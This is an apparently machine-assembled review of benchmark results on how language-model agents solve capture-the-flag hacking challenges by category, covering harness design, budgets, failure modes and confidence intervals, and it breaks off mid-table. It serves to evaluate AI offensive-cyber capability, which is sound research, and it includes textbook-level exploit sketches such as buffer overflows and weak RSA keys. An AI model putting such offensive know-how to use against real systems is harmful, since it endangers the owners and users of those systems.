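# Which capture-the-flag categories language-model agents solve and which they fail

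## The challenge categories and how a category score is read

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are security puzzles that a player solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. Universities, AI developers and government institutes use them to measure how well language models can hack. Competition organisers sort the puzzles into categories such as web, cryptography, reverse engineering and binary exploitation. The evidence has changed quickly, and it gives mixed support to the common belief that AI agents do well on web and cryptography but badly on memory-corruption bugs and multi-step reverse engineering.

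*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) explains why early models struggled with some categories. A compiled program is not language in any useful sense, so a model that reads text had little to work with. Attacking one takes a long interactive session with a debugger, which early models could not carry out. Many challenges also used deliberately odd formats. Cryptography puzzles mostly come as readable code, and models solved those first. These obstacles shrank once models could run tools, read the error messages and try again. As of mid-2026, the paper describes binary exploitation as the category that models took longest to start solving and then improved at fastest.

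Older measurements don't fit the belief neatly either. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran three models from 2024 and 2025 on 180 university-level challenges. On average the agents solved 27% of the miscellaneous challenges, 18% in reverse engineering, 18% in web, 11% in binary exploitation, 10% in cryptography and 5% in forensics. Binary exploitation is low, as expected, but cryptography is slightly lower and reverse engineering is level with web. The two lowest categories, cryptography and forensics, are the ones Macaulay and colleagues name as strong based on earlier benchmarks. Newer models do far better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tasks.

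### The six categories

In jeopardy, the usual competition format, teams work on separate challenges and earn points for each flag they submit. (In the other format, attack-defence, teams protect their own systems while attacking everyone else's.) A flag is typically a phrase in curly brackets after the competition's name. A benchmark checks a flag by comparing two strings, so it needs no human judge, and it normally gives no partial credit.

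The university-level benchmark in *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) and the professional-level benchmark in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) use the same six categories.

In a web challenge, the solver gets the address of a running web application, and often its source code. The solver must find a flaw in how the application handles input or identity, such as a form field whose contents end up inside a database command. A browser, a command-line client such as curl and some short scripts are usually enough. In one Cybench example, a login page requires a username, a password and three one-time codes. The source files reveal the username and password, and the check on the one-time codes compares values so loosely that it accepts an input of the wrong type. The solver's copy of the files contains only a dummy flag, and the real one is on the server, so the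 solver has to exploit the flaw as well as find it.

A cryptography ("crypto") challenge gives the solver either an encrypted message, usually with the script that produced it, or access to a server that encrypts things on request. Modern ciphers are secure when used properly, so the solver looks for a mistake in how the author used one. For example, if the author built an RSA key from two secret prime numbers that are very close together, a short search finds both, and the solver can decrypt the message. Solvers normally use Python and SageMath, a mathematics system.

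Reverse engineering ("rev") means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In a simple case, the program asks for a password, scrambles it by a fixed rule and compares the result with stored bytes. The solver works out the rule and reverses it to recover the password from those bytes. Often the flag is already in the file in a disguised form, so there is nothing to attack. Players use decompilers such as Ghidra, which turn machine code back into something like source code, and symbolic-execution tools such as angr, which calculate what input would make the program reach a given point.

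Binary exploitation ("pwn") also starts from a compiled program, but a copy runs on a server that holds the flag. The solver must understand the program, find a bug that corrupts its memory, and use that bug to take control. In the textbook example, a program reserves space for a short name and never checks the length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address of the code the program should run next. The tools are a debugger, a disassembler and a script that exchanges data with the server. Difficulty depends heavily on which protections the challenge author left on, such as randomised memory addresses.

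A forensics challenge gives the solver a disk image, a memory dump, a recording of network traffic or a damaged file. The solver searches it for something hidden or deleted, using file-recovery tools, traffic viewers and a lot of scripting. In one NYU challenge, the solver gets a text file of seemingly random numbers and has to turn them back into the black and white squares of a QR code.

The miscellaneous ("misc") category covers challenges that fit no other category. The solver may get a phone app, a large set of data or an unusual server. There is no standard toolkit, and part of the work is finding out what kind of puzzle it is. One NYU example is an Android app that appears to do nothing, which the solver analyzes with Java tools.

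### Agents, harnesses and budgets

An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, prompts and limits. On each turn in Cybench, the model wrote a response containing one command, and the harness ran the command on a Linux machine and added the output to the model's memory. The harness kept only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges in memory, and it stopped after 15 turns.

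Every score measures a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Changing the harness can change which categories a model scores highest in. In *CTFusion*, GPT-4.1 solved 23% of reverse engineering challenges and 20% of web challenges with the EnIGMA harness, but 15% and 27% of the same challenges with D-CIPHER.

Evaluators also set a budget cap, which limits the money, tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), turns or time per attempt. An attempt that reaches the cap counts as failed. Lee and colleagues allowed about $3 per attempt, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) used the same figure with much newer models. The cap ended 45% of the failed attempts in *CTFusion*. Another 30% stalled for mechanical reasons that varied by category, so some of a category's apparent weakness comes from these stalls. In pwn,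 scripts waited forever for a reply that the target program never sent, while in cryptography, searches with poorly set bounds ran without end.

The cap will lower scores more in categories with long challenges than in those with short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. For around 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks, agents succeeded only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. If an agent was still making gains when its budget ran out, its capped score is a lower bound on what it could solve.

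The solve rate is the share of challenges whose flag the agent submits correctly. Because agents behave differently from run to run, many evaluators allow several attempts and report pass@k, the share of challenges solved at least once in k attempts. Pass@k can be much higher than the success rate of individual attempts. On the NYU challenges in *CTFusion*, 5.2% of individual attempts succeeded, but pass@3 was about 14%. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a challenge has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in three independent tries and, according to Anthropic, about a 42% chance of solving it all three times. A pass@3 score for web challenges is therefore not comparable to a single-attempt score for pwn challenges.

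### Small categories

Cybench has 40 tasks, of which two are pwn and four are forensics. If an agent solved both pwn tasks and none of the forensics ones, a chart would show 100% beside 0%. That gap would look decisive even though it rested on only six tasks.

A 95% confidence interval shows how little that chart establishes. It gives a range of true rates compatible with the result, where the true rate is the share the agent would solve over an endless supply of similar challenges. The method for computing the range should capture the true rate 95% of the time. The formula most people learn doesn't work here, because it gives an interval of zero width whenever the score is 0% or 100%, even if the score comes from only two tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks and found that even with 100 questions its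 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

They recommend the Wilson interval, among others. So did Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, for small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still picks it for pass-or-fail data. With p for the share solved, n for the number of challenges and z = 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

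(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For two solves out of two, p is 1 and the term under the root reduces to z²/4n². Since z² is about 3.84, z²/2n is 0.96. The interval runs from (1 + 0.96 − 0.96)/2.92, or 34%, to (1 + 0.96 + 0.96)/2.92, or 100%.

If an agent solves none of four challenges, p is 0 and z²/2n is 0.48. The interval runs from (0.48 − 0.48)/1.96 = 0% to (0.48 + 0.48)/1.96 = 49%.

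So the agent's true rate in pwn could be as low as 34%, and its true rate in forensics as high as 49%. If the agent solved two of these six tasks and chance alone decided which two, both would be the pwn tasks one time in 15. That would be suggestive if someone had predicted the gap beforehand. But six categories make 15 pairs of categories, and a reader who scans them all has a fair chance of finding a lopsided one.

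The table shows the same formula's results for an agent that solves no challenges, using the category sizes from Zhang et al. and Shao et al.

| Category | Tasks in Cybench | Highest true rate compatible with 0 solved | Challenges in NYU CTF Bench | Highest true rate compatible with 0 solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 16 | 19% | 52 | 7% |
| Web | 8 | 32% | 19 | 17% |
| Reverse engineering | 6 | 39% | 51 | 7% |
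| Forensics | 4 | 49% | 15 | 20% |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 49% | 24 | 14% |
| Binary exploitation | 2 | 66% | 39 | 9% |

Scores near 50% have wider confidence intervals. An agent that solves 8 of the 16 cryptography tasks in Cybench has an interval from 28% to 72%. The 5% average for forensics in *CTFusion* comes from combinations of model and harness that each scored either 0% or 7.14%. The set has 14 forensics challenges, so 7.14% is a single solve.

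Pooling the categories gives a bigger sample but can't show how they differ. Bowyer and colleagues argue that each sub-task of a benchmark needs to be analyzed separately, with its own sample size. Even the Wilson interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the challenges were independent random draws. In practice, benchmark builders choose them by hand and often take several from the same event.

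### Labels and difficulty

Organisers assign the categories without a common standard. One Cybench task carried both the web and misc labels in its original competition, and Zhang and colleagues classified it as web because that label was more descriptive. Cybench has four misc tasks, so one such decision noticeably changes the misc score.

Many challenges also mix skills. Nearly all pwn work without source code begins with reverse engineering, so an agent can fail a pwn challenge before it reaches the exploitation. The category descriptions that Shao and colleagues give overlap: forensics requires some reverse engineering, certain rev challenges end in an attack on a live server, and misc includes phone apps that the solver must decompile. An agent can also solve a challenge without using the skill its category is meant to test. Lee and colleagues describe a pwn challenge in which the program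 reads a memory address from the user and jumps to it. The program already contains a function that prints the flag, so the agent earned credit for binary exploitation by looking up that function's address and entering it, without corrupting any memory.

Broken challenges can also lower a category's score. Anthropic warns that when a strong model scores 0% on a task over many attempts, the task is usually at fault. Lee and colleagues found problems in 26 of 210 NYU challenges, and most of those they could not repair were pwn or web. Leaving the unrepaired challenges in would have lowered agents' scores in those two categories for failing challenges that nobody could solve.

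Nobody matches difficulty across categories. In the NYU set, the challenge authors assign between 1 and 500 points by their own judgement. Shao and colleagues print one sample challenge from each of the six categories; the cryptography sample is worth 500 points and the other five are worth 50 or 75. Each challenge counts the same in a solve rate, whatever its points. Difficulty varies even more between benchmarks. InterCode-CTF, an early one built from a high-school competition, has beginner puzzles, while others use challenges from professional events. Zhang and colleagues use a less subjective measure, first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. In Cybench it ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, and the longest time is for a cryptography task.

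## Beginner challenges from picoCTF

Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, an annual competition aimed at high-school students, and keeps the old challenges online for practice. In 2023, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues turned 100 of them into a benchmark called InterCode-CTF, which they described in *Language Agents as Hackers*. As far as they knew, nobody had tested language models across the full range of CTF skills before.

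The tasks are easy. Two team members with rudimentary security skills solved each challenge on the website, rebuilt it inside a Linux container and solved it again there. They finished all 100 in six hours, about three and a half minutes per task. The rebuilding skewed the mix of categories. The set has only two web challenges, because the container had no browser, and only four in binary exploitation. A third of the tasks are "general skills", picoCTF's category for basic command-line work.

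Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a plain prompt and ten turns per task, and it solved 40 of the 100 tasks. It solved 61% of the general skills tasks, 47% in forensics, 26% in reverse engineering and 21% in cryptography, plus both web tasks and none of the four pwn tasks. The web and pwn scores fit the common belief about agents, but they rest on six tasks. The belief doesn't hold in the two larger categories, where GPT-4 did slightly worse at cryptography, supposedly a strength, than at reverse engineering.

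GPT-4 never solved a task after its fourth turn. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same command with small adjustments until it ran out of turns. The 2023 scores therefore mostly reflect tasks that GPT-4 could solve with its first idea. Yang and colleagues note that tasks outside the general skills category usually take more steps.

Some of the failures had little to do with security. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, found in the logs that many of the agent's scripts crashed because the container lacked Python libraries, typically ones for encryption and large-number arithmetic, and the agent often couldn't install them. In one RSA challenge, the agent correctly saw that it had to factor a large number, but it ran out of time trying to compute the factors itself instead of looking them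 up in an online database. Problems like these probably lowered the score for cryptography more than for most other categories.

### The 2024 rerun

For *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (December 2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reran the benchmark at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Their best agent solved 81 of the 85 tasks they kept, with up to five attempts at each.

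| Category | GPT-4, 2023 | Palisade's agent, 2024 | Tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20/33 (61%) | 29/29 (100%) | 4 |
| Reverse engineering | 7/27 (26%) | 25/26 (96%) | 1 |
| Cryptography | 4/19 (21%) | 14/15 (93%) | 4 |
| Forensics | 7/15 (47%) | 10/12 (83%) | 3 |
| Binary exploitation | 0/4 (0%) | 1/1 (100%) | 3 |
| Web | 2/2 (100%) | 2/2 (100%) | 0 |
| Total | 40/100 (40%) | 81/85 (95%) | 15 |

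The percentages here are calculated from the counts. The paper reports 91% for forensics, but ten out of twelve is 83%, and the category counts add up to 81 only if the forensics count is ten.

Turtayev and colleagues dropped twelve tasks that needed unavailable internet resources, two that required looking at images, and one whose website had changed and no longer matched the flag. Leaving out tasks an agent cannot solve makes sense, but the cuts removed three of the four pwn tasks. The agent solved the remaining one, and one solve out of one is compatible with a true success rate as low as 21%.

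Other evaluators use different subsets of the tasks, so two scores on "InterCode-CTF" may not cover the same challenges. The *InterCode* version in Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-to-run tests, has 78 tasks. Palisade compares its 95% with 72% for the EnIGMA harness, but EnIGMA's score is on the full 100 tasks. If all 72 tasks that EnIGMA solved are among Palisade's 85, its score on those 85 would be 85%, and the gap would be much smaller.

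Between 2023 and 2024 the model, the tools, the prompting and the number of attempts all changed. The change of model explains less of the improvement than one might expect. Palisade's agent ran mainly on GPT-4o, but when Turtayev and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 in the original harness with one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks and GPT-4 solved 40. Ten attempts per task raised GPT-4o's total to 43. GPT-4o solved 81 tasks in the new harness with five attempts per task, although a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote a plan partway through each attempt.

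Most of the changes to the harness were simple. The original harness showed the model its last five commands and cut each output to 500 characters. Palisade's kept the whole history and allowed 3,500 characters per output. It ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security work, and came with the packages the model had tried to use in earlier runs. It also included a tool that automates known attacks on weak RSA keys. Palisade raised the turn limit from 10 to 30, partly because agents had been finding flags with no turns left to submit them.

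Turtayev and colleagues give most of the credit to ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes a thought about what it has seen before choosing each command. Their first ReAct agent solved 83% of the tasks. They also tried an agent that made a plan and then carried it out, and another that explored several candidate commands at each step. Both solved more tasks than the original design but fewer than ReAct.

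Turtayev and colleagues also tested the finished agent with one change undone at a time. The largest drop, ten tasks, came from replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The agent solved eight fewer tasks when they went back to reading commands out of the model's text. The new harness had made the model answer in a fixed format, so that its commands ran and its flags arrived in the right form. The agent solved four fewer tasks when limited to 10 turns again, and three fewer without either the planning step or the extra packages. Differences of three or four tasks may be noise, because they had seen agents solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

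These tests never removed ReAct or reduced the number of attempts, so the evidence for ReAct comes from the comparison between agent designs. They also report only totals, so they don't show which change raised which category. Adding the missing libraries may explain part of the rise in cryptography from 4 solves to 14, but probably not all of it, because the agent solved only three fewer tasks across all categories without the extra packages. That agent, however, had 30 turns to install what it needed. Memorized flags may also have helped a little, since the agent got nine right when told to submit flags without solving anything.

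Another result from the same month shows how much the harness matters at this level. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2024), in *HackSynth*, built a set of 120 picoCTF challenges, 40 of which are also in InterCode-CTF. GPT-4o solved 41 of the 120, or 34%. The harness gave the model only the first 250 characters of each command's output, and the model planned its next step from a running summary.

When one of the eight models Muzsai and colleagues tested beat another overall, it also did at least as well in every category, with a single exception due to one cryptography challenge. On easy puzzles, a better model therefore seems to gain in every category, whereas the researchers had expected different models to excel in different ones.

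### CTFAgent and human teams

Ji and colleagues tested whether models fail because they lack knowledge or because they can't apply it. They built a quiz from about 2,000 pieces of technical knowledge in 1,084 write-ups (published explanations of how players solved past challenges). GPT-4o got 88% of the questions right with multiple-choice options and 51% without them. The models knew most of the techniques but often failed to match them to a situation.

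Their agent, CTFAgent, tries to fix this with a searchable store of the same knowledge. When the model opens code, the system looks for similar vulnerable code and adds the two closest notes to the conversation. For instance, if the program reads more input than it has reserved space for, the model receives a note on buffer overflows. Once the model proposes an attack, the system searches again, this time for notes on how to carry it out.

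CTFAgent also has better tools. The model can interact with a remote program line by line, whereas older harnesses returned nothing until the connection closed. It can also use IDA Pro, a commercial decompiler whose output is easier to read than that of the free Ghidra. When the model misuses a tool, CTFAgent gives it a hint.

CTFAgent, using GPT-4 Turbo with one attempt per task, solved 73 of the 100 InterCode tasks. Without the notes, it solved 59, with most of the loss in reverse engineering (from 19 to 13) and cryptography (from 11 to 6). Without the better tools, it solved 61, and its pwn solves fell from two to none, which makes sense because pwn tasks require the solver to exchange data with a running program.

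Ji and colleagues then ran o1-preview on the remaining tasks, and it solved 11 more. The combined total includes 31 of the 33 general skills tasks, 13 of the 15 forensics tasks and 2 of the 4 pwn tasks. Palisade had kept only 29, 12 and 1 tasks in those categories, so at least four of the tasks it dropped could be solved in a different setup.

CTFAgent solved 19 of the 46 challenges in picoCTF 2024, a competition with nearly 7,000 teams. It scored 1,875 points, which put it in the top 23.6%. Ji and colleagues then compared its score in each category with the average for human teams that also finished on exactly 1,875 points.

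| Category | Solved by CTFAgent | Points compared with human teams on the same total |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 7/8 (88%) | Lower |
| Forensics | 4/8 (50%) | About equal |
| Web | 3/7 (43%) | Lower |
| Cryptography | 2/6 (33%) | Higher |
| Reverse engineering | 2/7 (29%) | Higher |
| Binary exploitation | 1/9 (11%) | About equal |

(The paper's category sizes add up to 45, one short of the total it gives.)

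The two columns give nearly opposite answers about which categories agents are good at, depending on whether "good" means solving most of the challenges or outscoring comparable people. CTFAgent solved a larger share of the miscellaneous challenges than of any other category, but it trailed people there. It beat people in cryptography and reverse engineering while failing most of the challenges in both. In pwn it was level with comparable teams, and both scored very little.

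Because every team in the comparison has the same total as the agent, an agent that is ahead in some categories must be behind in others. The comparison can show that an agent's profile differs from a typical human one, but it can't show that an agent is better than people in every category, because such an agent would have a higher total and Ji and colleagues would have compared it with stronger teams.

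Ji and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of work each category requires. Cryptography and reverse engineering mostly require reading code and spotting the flaw, and the notes help with that. They argue that web and miscellaneous challenges need interactive graphical tools, which CTFAgent couldn't operate. One such tool is Burp Suite, which lets a user inspect and change the traffic between a browser and a website.

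The first half of this explanation holds up fairly well, since removing the notes hurt reverse engineering and cryptography most on the InterCode tasks. The half about missing tools is less convincing for the miscellaneous category, which Ji and colleagues use in picoCTF to mean general skills, mostly command-line work. The agent also solved seven of the eight challenges in that category, so a human team could outscore it by only one, and a gap that small doesn't need a general explanation.

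A missing tool is a plausible but unproven explanation for the web results. Ji and colleagues also entered an older harness from the NYU benchmark, which solved 12 challenges in total. It solved three of the seven web challenges for 200 points, the same as CTFAgent, so CTFAgent's notes, decompiler and line-by-line connections did not improve its web score. Both agents lacking a necessary tool would explain the tie, but the two harnesses also tied in forensics, where CTFAgent kept up with people and nobody attributes the result to missing tools.

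Another possible cause is that the models know less about web attacks. The quiz involves no tools, and web was still the weakest category for four of the five models on the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 Turbo got 81% right in web and 91% in reverse engineering. The web questions may also be harder, since five undergraduate CTF players who took a sample of the quiz got only 12% of the open-ended web questions right. That was their lowest score in any category, though cryptography was close at 16%. To separate a lack of knowledge from a lack of tools, someone would have to give the same agent a browser and a tool like Burp Suite and run the web challenges again, which Ji and colleagues leave to future work.

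Anthropic entered Claude in picoCTF 2025, where it solved 32 of 41 challenges and finished 297th out of 10,460 teams. Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher was copying challenges into a chat window, and went much faster once it could use Kali Linux. The challenges were new, so Claude could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic doesn't break the result down by category, so the result can't settle the question about web challenges.

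### What an easy set can show about categories

Beginner challenges are good for checking whether an apparent weakness is real. Scores in 2023 gave good reason to think language models were bad at reverse engineering and cryptography, but those scores mostly reflected the harness rather than a lasting limit. Within about a year, agents with ordinary tools and the chance to try again were solving over 90% of the same kinds of task.

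Beginner challenges are much less useful for ranking categories once agents solve nearly all of them. Palisade's agent failed four tasks: two in forensics, one in cryptography and one in reverse engineering. Forensics has the lowest score of the six categories, but with only twelve tasks, the agent's true success rate could be from about 55% to 95%. High scores on easy tasks are also weak evidence of success on hard ones. An agent that can exploit a short program with one obvious bug may still fail on a large program with its protections on.

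These picoCTF sets can barely test the common belief that agents are strong in one of web and pwn and weak in the other, mainly because they leave out most of the relevant challenges. Web and pwn made up 16 of the 45 challenges that Ji and colleagues list for picoCTF 2024, but only 6 of the 100 in InterCode-CTF and 3 of Palisade's 85. Yang and colleagues had no browser in their container, and Palisade lacked the internet resources that some tasks needed. Muzsai and colleagues left out every challenge that gives each player a personal copy of the target, because picoCTF protects those with CAPTCHAs. Restrictions like these mainly affect challenges with a live target, which are common in web and pwn and harder to run in a benchmark than downloadable files.

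Evaluators have since moved on to harder challenges. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) no longer reports high-school CTF results because the challenges are too easy to be informative. *Skill or Shortcut?* by Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), who work at the Carnegie Mellon institute behind picoCTF, reports that the top 50 teams in the 2026 live competition all solved every challenge. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell to 5 minutes, compared with between 40 and 340 minutes in the five previous years. Kearns and colleagues can't see which tools the teams used, but they consider AI assistance the most plausible cause. They found no sign that the challenges had become easier or that solutions had leaked.

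## University challenges in NYU CTF Bench

NYU CTF Bench draws its challenges from CSAW, an annual security competition run by New York University. Over 3,000 students and professionals enter the qualifying round, and about a hundred teams reach the final. Shao and colleagues started with 568 CSAW challenges and kept 200 from 2017 to 2023 that they had checked by hand. Of these, 125 come from qualifying rounds and 75 from finals.

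The university challenges in NYU CTF Bench are much harder than the picoCTF puzzles in InterCode-CTF. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same harness and 40 turns on both benchmarks. It solved 87% of the InterCode-CTF tasks and 18% of the NYU ones.

Nearly every model in this section dates from 2023 to 2025 and is far behind the models of late 2026. A fairly small open model now comes close to the best scores of 2025. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports 20% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 23% for a version with further training, and 5% for another version. Evaluators have also tested newer models on the reverse-engineering challenges. The older results still show which categories models began to solve first.

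### Category results in 2024 and 2025

The original harness gave models a Linux command line and a tool for writing files, plus a disassembler and decompiler for pwn and rev challenges only. GPT-4 solved 10 of the 200 challenges with five attempts at each. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved eight each, and two open models solved none. Luck matters a lot with counts this low. For example, GPT-4 solved no miscellaneous challenges, while the weaker GPT-3.5 solved three.

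In *D-CIPHER*, Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) later reran that harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked out category results for EnIGMA from its published transcripts, and built their own harness, also called D-CIPHER. Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025) extended D-CIPHER in *CRAKEN*. In the table, every column after GPT-4's uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the counts are calculated from percentages.

| Category | Challenges | GPT-4, original harness | Original harness, rerun | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER | CRAKEN |
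|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 51 | 5 | 11 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| Cryptography | 52 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Binary exploitation | 39 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Web | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Forensics | 15 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 10 | 26 | 27 | 38 | 44 |

Contrary to common belief, all five agents in the table had a higher solve rate in reverse engineering than in cryptography, and they solved almost nothing in web. Macaulay and colleagues nevertheless count NYU CTF Bench among the benchmarks that show models to be strong in cryptography and weaker in obfuscated reverse engineering.

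Better harnesses accounted for most of the progress on picoCTF, but on NYU CTF Bench, replacing GPT-4 with a newer model in the original harness raised the number of solved challenges from 10 to 26. GPT-4 had five attempts at each challenge, while the later figures appear to come from single runs.

EnIGMA lets the model use a debugger interactively and hold a conversation with a remote server. Compared with the rerun of the original harness, it solved four more pwn challenges and two fewer in reverse engineering. That is what one would expect if interactive tools mainly help with attacks on running programs, but differences of this size prove little. (EnIGMA's developers also tested the tools directly, by taking them away.)

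D-CIPHER divides the work between several copies of a model. An "auto-prompter" first looks through the challenge files and writes the planner's instructions. The planner then breaks the challenge into tasks and gives each one to a new executor, which works on that task alone and returns a summary. D-CIPHER solved six more reverse-engineering challenges than EnIGMA and twice as many cryptography challenges, which Udeshi and colleagues attribute to breaking up long analyses.

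Case studies show that D-CIPHER's use of multiple executors can help or backfire. In a reverse-engineering challenge with a password check, its executors analyzed the program step by step and recovered the flag, while EnIGMA submitted plausible-looking guesses. In a cryptography challenge, each new D-CIPHER executor had to re-examine files an earlier one had read, and large data dumps filled its memory. EnIGMA kept refining a single brute-force script until it worked.

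Pwn scores also depended heavily on the auto-prompter. Without it, D-CIPHER solved 11 pwn challenges instead of 5, and no other category changed by more than one solve. Udeshi and colleagues examined five of the challenges that D-CIPHER solved only without the auto-prompter. In one, a misleading string led the auto-prompter to focus on the wrong variables. In two, it found nothing useful about the program. In the other two, it described the right attack, but the planner failed to carry it out. Some of the difference is probably luck, because removing the auto-prompter reduced GPT-4o's pwn solves from three to two. One of the five challenges, though labeled pwn, is an escape from a restricted Python environment and involves no memory corruption.

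CRAKEN gives D-CIPHER a searchable store of 1,298 write-ups, none of them from CSAW. Its best version solved 44 challenges, as many as D-CIPHER solved without the auto-prompter. Reverse engineering was the strongest category only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the CRAKEN paper describes it as the strongest for all five models tested. The other four did better on miscellaneous challenges. With both D-CIPHER and CRAKEN, every model did better on reverse engineering than on cryptography, pwn or web.

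In CRAKEN, GPT-4o gave up on 62% of challenges, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up on 0.5% and usually continued until it reached the $3 cap. Claude solved more than twice as many cryptography and pwn challenges as GPT-4o, but each solved two of the 19 web challenges, so giving up more often doesn't explain GPT-4o's poor web score.

### Which gaps in CTFusion are real

Lee and colleagues at KAIST ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with both EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each of the six combinations had three attempts at each of 180 NYU challenges, with a cap of about $3 per attempt.

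The paper gives only percentages, but the number of challenges in each category can be calculated from them. For instance, the pwn scores are 5.88%, 8.82%, 11.76% and 17.65%, which correspond to two, three, four and six challenges solved out of 34.

| Category | Challenges | Solved with EnIGMA (GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini) | Solved with D-CIPHER (same order) | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
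| Miscellaneous | 20 | 8, 4, 6 | 5, 4, 5 | 26.7% | 12–49% |
| Reverse engineering | 47 | 11, 9, 9 | 7, 6, 10 | 18.4% | 10–32% |
| Web | 15 | 3, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 2 | 17.8% | 6–43% |
| Binary exploitation | 34 | 4, 3, 6 | 3, 2, 4 | 10.8% | 4–25% |
| Cryptography | 50 | 8, 4, 6 | 7, 4, 2 | 10.3% | 5–22% |
| Forensics | 14 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 4.8% | 1–28% |

(Claude's solves with EnIGMA add up to 23, one more than the overall score in the paper implies.)

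The intervals use the Wilson formula, with the average as the share solved and the number of different challenges as the sample size. This sample size is deliberately cautious because all six combinations attempted the same 97 challenges. If one agent solves an easy challenge, the others probably solve it too, so running six agents provides much less information than testing six times as many challenges would. Counting all 282 results in reverse engineering and 300 in cryptography separately would make the gap between 18.4% and 10.3% look better established than it is.

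Several gaps between categories are real, at least for these particular challenges. All six combinations solved a higher share of the miscellaneous challenges than of the reverse engineering ones, and a higher share of the reverse engineering challenges than of those in either cryptography or pwn. This pattern would be unlikely if the challenges were equally hard for agents.

None of the gaps between categories is secure if the results are meant to apply beyond these challenges. With the cautious method, the difference between reverse engineering and cryptography ranges from 6 points in cryptography's favor to 23 points in reverse engineering's. Even for miscellaneous's 16-point lead over cryptography, the range just includes zero. Web's average is almost the same as reverse engineering's, but web has only 15 challenges, so its true rate could be well above or below that. The half-point difference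 between pwn and cryptography is not meaningful.

Some categories have a larger share of challenges from the finals, which are harder, but this explains little of the spread in success rates between categories. Agents succeeded on 6.5% of attempts at qualifying challenges and 3.4% of attempts at finals challenges. In the full benchmark, about three quarters of the pwn challenges come from qualifying rounds, compared with just under half in forensics. That difference alone would produce success rates of about 5.7% in pwn and 4.8% in forensics, a small gap in pwn's favor.

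### How the attempts failed

Lee and colleagues found that the agent reached the budget cap in 45% of failed attempts, stalled in 30%, and gave up in 24%. Of the two harnesses, EnIGMA most often failed by exploring until it ran out of budget (58% of its failures), while D-CIPHER most often stalled (39%).

A stall means that a program the agent had started never returned control. The pwn scripts that stalled were typically waiting for a particular reply, such as a prompt or a leaked memory address. A person would notice after a few seconds and press Ctrl-C, but in these runs a stall ended the attempt.

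The agents' searches in cryptography ran endlessly because the agents skipped the mathematics as well as failing to limit their loops. Many solutions try candidate keys or numbers by computer, but only after some mathematics has reduced the candidates to a manageable number.

In forensics, agents instead struggled with the size of the evidence, which can be a disk image, a memory dump or an archive of several gigabytes. They either timed out while scanning these files or never found the relevant part. Lee and colleagues found no dominant type of failure in the other categories.

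With a time limit on each command, the agent would regain control after a stall, and some of the stalled attempts might have succeeded. It is hard to say how much this would change the ranking, because the paper doesn't report stalls by category. A time limit also wouldn't fix cryptography attempts that lacked the necessary mathematics.

*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) introduces CTFTiny, a set of 50 NYU challenges put together to make testing cheaper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared each attempt with an expert's write-up and scored it on six aspects. Failed attempts scored about as well as successful ones on exploring the target and understanding its weakness, but much lower on carrying out the attack, on efficiency and on adapting when something went wrong. Scores were also lower in pwn and miscellaneous, probably because those challenges rely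 more on exchanges with a live server, according to the paper. A language model's grades are weaker evidence than recovered flags, but these grades are consistent with agents finding the bug and then failing to exploit it.

The solve rates on CTFTiny are far higher than on the full benchmark. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 of the 50 challenges using D-CIPHER:

| Category | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
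|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 13/16 | 11/16 | 6/16 |
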